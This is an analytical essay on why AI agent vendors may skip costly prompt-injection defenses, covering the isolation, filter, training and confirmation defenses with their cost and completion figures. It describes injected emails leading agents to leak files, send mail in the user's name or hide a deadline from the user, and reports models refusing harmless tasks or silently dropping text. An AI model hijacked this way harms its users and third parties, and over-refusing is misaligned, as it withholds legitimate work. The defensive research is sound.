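# Market incentives to skip costly prompt-injection defenses in AI agent products

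## What is prompt injection, and how can an agent be defended against it?

An AI agent is a product in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Prompt injection is an attack in which text that the agent reads makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The term dates from 2022. An attacker can inject instructions directly, by typing them to the model, or indirectly, without using the system, by planting them in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Indirect injection matters most for agents. NIST, the US standards agency, calls indirect attacks that cause an agent to take harmful actions "agent hijacking".

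Some defenses against prompt injection work fairly well, but they tend to make an agent slower, more expensive or less useful. The company that would have to build them may lose nothing when an attack succeeds. Whether these incentives lead companies to skip defenses they ought to build depends partly on technical facts about how agents work.

### The agent loop

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent works in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into six steps, two of them optional. In simplified form, the model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It picks a tool and specifies its inputs, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result is added to everything the model has read so far. This repeats until the model judges the task finished. *Kernel-Layer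 Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists running commands, writing files and making web requests among the actions an agent can take. The effects of these actions can outlast the session. Fooling an agent can therefore lead to unwanted actions as well as bad text.

The weak point is when the result comes back. The system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email deserve very different degrees of trust. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the software nevertheless joins them into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and the same layers of the network process all of it. Developers can put markers around the untrusted part and add a warning, but the model processes the markers as more text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such measures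 as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which engineers have largely solved. An attacker typed database commands into a web form and the database ran them. The fix was the parameterised query, which sends the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the contents can never run as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model has no internal distinction between "data" and "instruction" and only predicts the next token. The post instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but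 the post calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, the sensible aim is to make attacks rarer and less damaging, and to avoid using language models where the remaining risk is intolerable.

### An assistant with access to the inbox

For example, a user might ask for a summary of unread messages from an assistant that can read their inbox, open files and send mail. One message, from a stranger, might contain text meant for the assistant rather than the user. An attacker who has no password or malware can send such a message with just an email address.

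*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) examines a very similar assistant. According to the paper, an attacker might want the assistant to extract confidential information, send messages in the user's name, or delete or hide things the user needs to see. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives examples of the first two. In a hypothetical case, the agent forwards the user's tax documents to an outsider. In a demonstration against OpenAI's own browser agent, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

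Prompt injection can also make an agent hide information from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from a public attack competition in which a marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user has no reason to look further. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. Such concealment affects incentives as well as security, because a customer who never learns of an attack can't complain about it, sue over it or switch to a safer product.

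The same competition gives a rough idea of how often attacks work. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. But attackers can send email in bulk for little money. If a message worked 0.5 percent of the time, sending it to 10,000 inboxes would hijack about fifty assistants.

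### Isolation, confirmation and tool restriction

Three families of defense try to limit the harm an agent can do when the model is fooled. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle strictly: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

Isolation keeps untrusted content away from the part of the system that decides what to do. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a design with two models. The first takes the user's request and controls the tools, but never receives untrusted content such as a stranger's email. The second reads the email but has no tools. Its output goes into a variable that the first model can pass along without reading. Instructions planted in the email can still manipulate the second model, but that model can't open a file or send anything.

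The text the model writes is still exposed. If the user asked for a draft reply, a model that follows injected instructions still writes the draft, which may contain the attacker's words or confidential details from the model's input. In a looser version of this defense, the agent fixes its list of actions before it opens any mail. If the user asks for a summary, the plan has no sending step, and nothing in the inbox can add one. If the plan does include sending an email, injected text can still influence its contents and recipients.

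Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this defense to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. That seems right for summaries, but less so for a request like "do whatever my accountant asks in the latest message", where the user wants the email to determine what the agent does. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, and find that many defenses look effective on existing benchmarks because those benchmarks mostly leave such tasks out. A defense that suppresses outside content does well on a test where the agent never has to act on that content. None of the eight defenses they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

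Confirmation means that the agent asks a person before it acts. The inbox assistant would show the user the outgoing message and wait for approval. An attentive user would notice tax documents going to an unknown address, but might well miss information concealed in a draft that looks normal. Reviewing an email is also harder through a voice interface than on a desktop. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against exempting actions that look safe, such as mail to colleagues, though vendors may be tempted to do so. With that exemption, confirmation would still stop leaks to outsiders, but the agent could send a message asking a coworker to approve something dangerous without the user reviewing it. Confirmation also depends on users continuing to read the requests after the first few dozen.

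Tool restriction removes or narrows what the agent can do. If the assistant can read mail but not send it, it can't send the resignation letter, although its summary can still mislead. Softer versions can allow mail only to existing contacts, or have the agent commit to the tools a request needs while the system switches off the rest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class this last version as a basic form of isolation; the families of defenses overlap somewhat.

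It is harder to decide which tools to remove. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, uses Willison's term for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Together, these make data theft possible. A related guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, allows an agent to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change things outside itself. The inbox assistant does all three. Removing one changes the product, since an assistant that can't send mail can't reply, and one that can't read strangers' mail can't triage an inbox. McKerchar thinks the dangerous combination is also the one customers want. David C relays a stricter rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the assistant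 shouldn't be able to open the user's files while it reads a stranger's message, because the stranger has no right to open them.

### Why filters and training give no guarantee

A more convenient approach is to leave the product's design alone and stop the attack from working on the model. A filter can screen incoming text for injected instructions before the agent acts on it, or the model can be trained to ignore them. Both methods are commercially appealing because the agent keeps all its features and users don't have to click on anything.

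Attackers can get past filters by rephrasing their attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defenses with adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defense they face. One purpose-built filter blocked every fixed attack on a small OpenAI model, but 28 percent of adaptive attacks succeeded. Some defenses built into the system's design did hold up against adaptive attacks. Attacks have also become harder to recognize. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. To catch an attack written as a plausible message about office business, a filter has to do something close to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

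Training models to resist prompt injection is the stronger candidate, and it has improved a great deal. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on its Opus 5 model across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

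I don't think that conclusion follows yet.

Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, a true success rate of around 2 percent could still produce no successful attacks in the test, and real attackers look for whatever the tests missed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), from November, finds that frontier models still fall to attacks that adapt. Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a success rate of zero in a constrained coding environment. On a system that operates a graphical interface, the rate was 17.8 percent for a single attempt and 78.6 percent by the two-hundredth, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards. A single success rate is therefore of little use in judging a product without the setting and the number of attempts.

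More training does not always help. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Zorz (2026) reports a case in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and suggests that a large collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times. Teaching models to rank trusted instructions above other text reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). OpenAI trains its browser agent against its own automated attacker but still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

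Training a model to resist injected instructions also has a less visible drawback. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) shows that models which resist these instructions often do so by discarding any text that looks like one. A translation tool may silently drop a sentence from a customer's review because it is phrased as a command. This is a defect in a translation tool, though it may be worth accepting in an agent that moves money.

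### Who is involved

Suppose an accounting firm buys the inbox assistant for its staff. The *model provider* trained the language model. The *agent vendor* built the assistant around that model and sold it. The firm is the *deployer*, the accountant who types the requests is the *user*, and the clients whose tax returns sit in the inbox are *third parties*. One company can have two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, sells a browser agent that runs on its own model.

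These parties control different defenses. The provider mostly controls training. The vendor controls isolation, which is part of the product's architecture, and chooses the default settings for confirmation. The deployer can switch off tools or keep the assistant out of certain folders, if the vendor offers those options. The user can read an approval request carefully or approve it without reading it closely. The clients control none of these defenses and may not know that an agent reads their mail.

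People disagree about who should be responsible for defending against prompt injection. The British government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, assigns the task of evaluating these systems to their "creators and consumers". OpenAI advises users of its browser agent to limit its access to logged-in accounts, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid very broad instructions. It also compares prompt injection to online scams. The Decoder objects that this comparison shifts responsibility onto users. It argues that people can learn to spot scams, but only the company can fix the technical flaw. The objection is persuasive about the model and the architecture, which customers cannot change. It is weaker about access, which users can often choose to limit, though they don't always have enough information to choose well.

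In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it, such as the harm to the firm's clients if the vendor leaves out a defense that would have protected them. The internalized share is the fraction of the expected harm that the vendor pays for. If a missing defense causes $100 of expected harm per customer each year, and the vendor bears $10 of that through refunds, legal claims and lost sales, the internalized share is 10 percent.

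Willison's two-model design has been public since 2023, and McKerchar found in 2026 that no mainstream agent framework had adopted it or its best-known successor. Vendors may have correctly judged that such designs cost more than they are worth to anyone. Or the designs may be worth their cost, and vendors may skip them because others bear the losses from attacks. Determining which explanation is right requires knowing who decides on a defense, who pays for it, and who is harmed without it.

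## What do the defenses cost in usefulness, time and money?

Vendors may be right to think that the drawbacks of the stronger defenses outweigh the benefits. These defenses add expense, because model providers charge by the token, and they make users wait longer. The largest drawback is usually that a defended agent fails to finish some legitimate work. Researchers have measured all three effects, though mostly on prototypes and often with models that are now old.

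### Extra model calls

Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defenses proposed in papers up to October 2025. They found that 33 need extra computation and that 18 rely heavily on an additional language model. About half attach to an existing agent as a plug-in, while seven require a large change to the agent's structure. By their count, 34 of the 41 can't handle context-dependent tasks, where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

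The AgentPI benchmark tests defenses on tasks that depend on what the agent reads. A task might require the agent to copy an account number from a document into a payment, choose between two actions according to what a page says, or follow the instructions in a file because the user asked it to. The table gives the measured running costs of eight defenses, as a percentage of the same agent's costs with no defense.

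| Defense | How it works | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | A model checks each action against the user's goal | 311% | 178% | 274% |
| Melon | Extra model runs check the agent's actions | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Tool Filter | A model removes tools the task doesn't seem to need | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Progent | Permission rules decide which tool calls may run | 79% | 104% | 111% |
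| Four prompt-based defenses | Developers reword, repeat or mark parts of the prompt | 94–105% | 97–107% | 94–108% |

Task Shield and Melon slow the agent down because it has to wait for their extra model calls. A job that took 20 seconds would take about a minute with Task Shield.

The extra cost per task is small. The undefended agent used about 4,500 input tokens and 470 output tokens per task on average, which comes to about 2 cents at an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Task Shield raises that to about 4 cents. A company that uses an agent to process invoices would hardly notice the increase, but a vendor that sells unlimited use for $20 a month would pay about $23 more each month for a customer who runs a thousand such tasks.

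On AgentPI, an attempt with Progent took 79 percent as long as an undefended one, but only because Progent refuses early. When its rules don't allow a tool call, it blocks the call and the run tends to end there, even if the user wanted that action. Agents with Progent completed fewer than 30 percent of legitimate tasks, so the time spent per completed task was more than 2.6 times that of one undefended attempt. Time and money per attempt are only comparable between defenses that complete a similar share of tasks.

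Wang and colleagues ran all of these tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Weak models perform poorly under restrictions, so the results may overstate how much usefulness a vendor would lose today. The measured delays should be closer to what a vendor would see now, since they come mostly from the number of model calls.

### Why the same defense can look cheap or ruinous

*AutoDojo* reports a much smaller loss for Progent, at most 7 percentage points of task completion across five models. One of the five was GPT-4o-mini, so a weak model can't explain the gap. The setups differed, and *AutoDojo* let Progent update its rules during a task, but the difference in tasks probably matters more.

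The figure comes from AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging. In a typical task, "Pay the bill in this file", the agent can tell from the request alone that it must read a file and then send money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six tasks that require the agent to change its plan along the way. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition and classifies about 20 as data-dependent. On either count, a defense that forces the agent to stick to its first plan loses little on most of this test.

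Li and colleagues built a harder benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions can't finish it.

Most defenses did badly on it. ProtectAI and PIGuard, two small classifiers that screen incoming text, could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, and task completion fell to nearly zero. Task completion also fell sharply with Tool Filter and with CaMeL and DRIFT, two designs that depend on an early plan. With Progent, it fell further as the number of tools grew, because accurate permissions become harder to write. Several prompt-based defenses and one other filter instead let too many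 attacks through.

The benchmark is deliberately severe, and no real customer's workload consists entirely of such tasks. It probably overstates the loss for a general-purpose assistant, while AgentDojo probably understates it. To estimate the loss for its own product, a vendor would need to know what share of the tasks the agent can plan in advance. If a defense lowers performance by 7 points on those tasks and by 50 points on the rest, and the rest make up 30 percent of the work, the average loss is about 20 points.

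Some defenses sharply reduce task completion even on the easier benchmark. *AutoDojo* found that PIGuard and ProtectAI cut completion by a quarter to a half on every model. DRIFT lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate from 70.2 percent to 45.6 percent, and CaMeL caused the largest loss on four of the five models. A large loss doesn't guarantee protection either, since adaptive attacks often get past filters.

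### Work that disappears without a trace

Benchmarks can also miss work that the agent leaves undone. They usually check whether the agent obeyed the injected instruction and whether its output still looks acceptable. A model that silently drops the suspicious sentence, as in the University of Illinois example of the translated review, passes both checks.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the source of that example, presents SecFid, a benchmark built to reveal such losses. Each test case contains a planted question, and the model's output differs depending on how it treats that question. Suppose the task is to list the universities in a document, and the planted question is "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that treats the question as an instruction answers "California". If the model treats it as part of the document, it adds Stanford to the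 list. If it discards the question, Stanford is missing.

The benchmark has 1,168 examples in translation, editing, extraction and counting. Its security score is the share of examples in which the model does not obey the planted text, and its fidelity score is the share in which it does not discard it. Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of model, defense and reasoning setting, and none did well on both. Four of them show the range:

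| Model and defense | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no added defense | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added defense | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |

SecAlign trains the model to prefer the user's instructions, and DefensiveTokens adds special tokens to the prompt. Their security scores are almost the same, but Hermon and colleagues found that their results differed on the examples that had hijacked the undefended Llama 3.1 8B. With SecAlign, the model handled the text correctly in 54 percent of these examples and discarded it in 37 percent. With DefensiveTokens, it handled the text correctly in 27 percent and discarded it in 60 percent. A buyer who saw only the security scores would have no reason to prefer either defense.

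The evidence for a tradeoff between security and fidelity is weaker for agents. In 252 scenarios with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 all had perfect security, with fidelity between 53 and 73 percent. Hermon and colleagues see the same tradeoff in these results, but two Llama models with no defense had fidelity of only 41 and 44 percent, so something other than a defense caused much of the loss. Adding SecAlign lowered those scores by about 4 and 12 points. The three commercial models beat the undefended Llama models on both security and fidelity, which is hard to reconcile with a strict tradeoff.

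Some of the loss also seems avoidable. Hermon and colleagues further trained a SecAlign model on only 2,894 pairs, rewarding it for handling planted text correctly rather than discarding it. On editing, which they had kept out of the training data, the share of discarded text fell from 53.5 to 16.8 percent, and the model still followed less than 1 percent of the planted questions. They tested one small model against fixed attacks, so the result may not hold against adaptive ones. Still, it suggests that developers lost some fidelity because they trained for security and never measured anything else.

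The paper also gives a rule for when discarding is worthwhile. Let *α* be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, *C*<sub>sec</sub> the cost of a hijack and *C*<sub>fid</sub> the cost of losing a legitimate passage. Discarding is cheaper when

*α* > *C*<sub>fid</sub> / (*C*<sub>fid</sub> + *C*<sub>sec</sub>).

If discarding a harmless passage costs $1 and a hijack costs $99, the agent should discard any passage with more than a 1 percent chance of being an attack. In a translation service, where losing a sentence might cost more than a hijack, the threshold could be above 50 percent. In the first example, a vendor that pays the full cost of a lost passage but only a tenth of the cost of a hijack would set the threshold at about 9 percent instead of 1, and would let through many passages that its customers would want it to stop.

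### Designs that plan without reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design, develops Willison's idea of using two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that finds the notes, has them summarized and sends the summary to the colleague.
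2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs the notes summarized, the interpreter gives them to a second model that has no tools, and stores the answer in another variable.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the security policy allows that data to go to that recipient.

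As with any plan fixed in advance, hidden instructions can spoil the summary but can't add a step. If the program contains an "if" statement, outside text can influence which branch runs, but the planning model wrote every branch beforehand.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that most of CaMeL's unfinished tasks failed because the agent had committed to a plan too early. Sometimes a tool's result shows that another action is needed. An ordinary agent would take the extra step, but CaMeL can take it only if its program already allows for it. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model must write code to handle results it won't see. This is a modest job, and they need to do it only once for each set of tools.

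FIDES, from Microsoft, is more flexible because it plans one step at a time. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and hides untrusted data in variables. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner calls the email tool but receives only the name of a variable. It then queries an isolated model, which can answer only yes or no, to check whether the variable contains a meeting request. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" or supply a false date, but could not tell the planner to do something else. Costa and colleagues tested a version without the yes-or-no restriction, which few AgentDojo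 tasks need.

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 50 percent of tasks under its security policies, averaged over AgentDojo's four areas, while an ordinary agent with no policies completed 84 percent. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a "basic planner", but that planner was an ordinary agent under the same policies, which blocked much of its work. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES came within 6.3 percent of the agent with no policies, but only with its policy checks switched off. In the GPT-4o tests, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES without those checks and none succeeded with them.

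### What isolation costs with newer models

Peters-Gill and colleagues published newer figures for CaMeL in October 2026. They tested systems in which one agent delegates work to several others, both without CaMeL and with CaMeL protecting each agent separately. The benchmarks were AssetOpsBench, which involves managing industrial equipment, and their own multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

| Model | Equipment tasks, without → with CaMeL | AgentDojo version, without → with CaMeL |
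|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |

Better models seem to lose fewer points, as one would expect if they write better plans, but the pattern is uneven. Fable 5 lost 21 points on the equipment tasks, more than the much older GPT-4.1. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 points.

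Protecting each agent separately also leaves a gap, because one agent can pass untrusted text to another, which then treats it as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by making agents send instructions and data through separate channels. With that change, GPT-5.5 completed 79.5 percent of the equipment tasks and 66.0 percent of the AgentDojo tasks. They call the drop in completed tasks modest for the strongest models. That seems generous for AgentDojo, where GPT-5.5's failure rate rose from 13 percent without CaMeL to 34 percent. They ran CaMeL without any policies on where data may go. Adding such policies would give a vendor more protection, but its agents would probably complete fewer tasks.

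The loss is larger for agents that look at a screen and click. A planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for cookie banners, login pages and failed clicks that may never appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, got this to work by having the planner write programs with many alternative branches. The programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. Frontier models kept at most 57 percent of their usual performance, although some small open models improved. A vendor of a general-purpose browser agent could hardly accept a loss of that size across the whole product.

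CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times the usual input tokens and 2.73 times the usual output tokens on the median AgentDojo task, the most of any defense it compared. That would nearly triple the bill for the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the increase to a second model, which roughly doubles the number of calls. It estimates that the second model could need more than ten seconds to go through ten emails at the speeds of the time. Agents could shorten the wait by reading the emails in parallel, though this would not reduce the bill. The same paper reports that storing earlier results and using ordinary code to read structured data can save up to 50 percent in tokens and time. Costa and colleagues say that they did not optimize FIDES for efficiency. Engineering can probably reduce the running costs a good deal,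 but it will help less with tasks that an agent can't plan without first reading the data.

### Is training a cheaper substitute?

A model provider pays once to train a model to better resist prompt injection and can spread the cost over every customer. The agent vendor gets the more resistant model without redesigning anything, and each task costs about the same as before.

Tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues show how attractive it can be to switch models instead of adding a defense. They ran 949 attack cases on each model without CaMeL, leaving the model's own training as the only protection. Attacks succeeded in 36.1 percent of cases against GPT-4.1, 24.6 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Adding CaMeL to GPT-4.1 cut successful attacks to 0.5 percent but lowered task completion by 40 points. Adding it to GPT-5.5 lowered task completion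 by 13 points, with no security benefit that the benchmark could detect. A vendor using GPT-4.1 could have got most of the protection, and a more capable agent, by moving to GPT-5.5.

This is the best argument vendors have for skipping isolation, but it depends on the attacks tested, which were fixed and came from a well-known benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks used rather than immunity, and point to the public competition by Dziemian and colleagues, in which attacks succeeded against every model. Training has made successful attacks much rarer, but it does not limit what a successful attack can do.

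It may also reduce usefulness in a way that is harder to see than CaMeL's effect. SecFid found that models with no added defense, including Claude Opus 4.6, discarded text. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo. That count apparently covers several setups, since the model completed 69 percent of the tasks without CaMeL. On the 45 tasks it did not refuse, it completed 91 percent without CaMeL and 84 percent with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model recognized a benchmark about prompt injection and became cautious. If so, ordinary customers would rarely see these refusals. If the same caution appeared in a real product, it could reduce usefulness more than CaMeL does.

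More reasoning while the agent runs also helps, but the vendor or customer pays for it on every task. In Hermon and colleagues' tests, high reasoning effort raised security by 12.6 points on average and left fidelity about the same.

A low attack success rate covers only the attacks that testers tried, and they have to measure it again for each new model. Isolation with CaMeL doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack, because the interpreter won't run a step that isn't in the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current interpreter can miss some of the ways untrusted data influences a result, but isolation still rules out whole classes of action. A well-trained model is probably the better choice for an agent whose worst mistake is a misleading summary. But if an agent can transfer money or delete records, an attack success rate of 1 percent may be far too high,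 and it may be worth isolating at least the dangerous tools even though the agent will complete fewer tasks.

### Who pays

The vendor pays for extra tokens if it sells a flat subscription, and the customer pays if the vendor charges by use. Users face the delays and unfinished tasks, and the vendor later loses sales because of them. Permission rules and data labels take skilled work, which the vendor or the deployer's staff may have to do. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 10 of the 41 defenses need a person to take part, for example by writing a policy or granting a permission.

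The drawbacks of these defenses are much easier to see than the benefit. A customer notices within a day that an assistant is slow or keeps giving up, but may never learn that it blocked an attack. A vendor that wants to win a product trial therefore has a reason to avoid the defenses with the most visible drawbacks, even if they are worth having. The table lists the main drawbacks, who is affected first, and the kind of assurance each defense gives.

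| Defense | Main cost | Who pays first | Kind of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and markers | Almost no extra time or tokens | Vendor | A measured success rate, often poor |
| Filters | A quarter to a half of task completion for two classifiers in *AutoDojo* | Users, in lost work | A measured rate that adaptive attacks can raise |
| Checks by extra model calls | Two to three times the running time, in Wang and colleagues' tests | Users, in waiting; vendor or customer, in tokens | A measured rate |
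| Tool restriction | Little running cost, but from a few points of completion to most of it | Users, in lost work; whoever writes the rules | Firm for blocked tools, none for misuse of permitted ones |
| Isolation | 5 to 21 points of completion for the two newest models tested by Peters-Gill and colleagues; nearly three times the tokens for CaMeL | Vendor, in redesign and tokens; users, in lost work | Outside text can't add actions, but can corrupt content |
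| Training | Some discarded text and possibly refusals; little extra cost per task | Model provider, in training; users, in lost content | A measured rate, which changes with each model |
| Confirmation | Time and attention | Users or the deployer's staff | Depends on whether the person notices |

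## Do approval prompts protect users?

Approval prompts are cheap to build because they don't require a second model or a redesign. The user has to judge each action and takes on much of the blame for a harmful one, because the record includes their approval.

Much of the data on how people handle approval prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before most edits and commands.

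### How users answer

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The figure was 93 percent in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, since attentive users would also approve nearly all of them if nearly every command were harmless.

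Anthropic contrasts prompts for individual commands with plans for whole tasks, which users reject 39 percent of the time. That rate suggests users read the plans, but people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, and few developers have a preference about a routine command. Users may also read a plan without judging it independently. In a randomized trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86 percent of cases, they chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favor.

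Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost anything. The Decoder's summary of an earlier Anthropic study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rises as users gain experience.

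*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without review, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to help (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how much damage prompts prevented, because they cover only cases where damage occurred. They do suggest that poor prompt design causes some of the inattention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line.

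Vendors also should not treat repeated approvals as consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that these approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

### A test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic also ran a controlled test, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

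The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published counts are enough to reconstruct every combination:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the automated check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 instead of 937. The testers added almost nothing to the automated check, and they were no better at catching the commands it missed.

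Users also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but people who had clicked through 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

Real users may do better than the testers, because the testers were paid to get through a task and had none of their own code or data at stake. Anthropic was also testing its own product at a time when it wanted to make that product the default. The automated check may have had an easy job too, because it compares each command with the user's request, and a command swapped in from outside probably had little to do with the task.

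The study also covered dangerous commands of all kinds, not just those caused by an attacker. An injected command can look like an ordinary step in the task, which would make it harder for people and software to catch. I think the 13.6 percent figure is good evidence that routine prompts provide weak protection, but it isn't an estimate of how often users stop prompt injection.

### When people do better

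A very different study got a much higher figure. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The analysis covered 113 participants in three groups:

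- 34 people approved or denied every action, and blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching ones.
- 44 people saw only the actions that a model had flagged, and blocked 53.9 percent.
- 35 people wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action. They blocked about 40 percent.

The study's conditions made it easier for participants to catch overreach. Sessions took only about 11 minutes, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Participants had also answered questions beforehand about which actions they would want an assistant to take, which may have made them more alert. They may also have welcomed some of the actions they approved. For example, 88 percent of the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

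The second group's result casts the most doubt on approval prompts. The model had flagged all seven overreaching actions, so each one that went through did so only because a user approved it. Better detection alone doesn't help much if users then approve the flagged actions.

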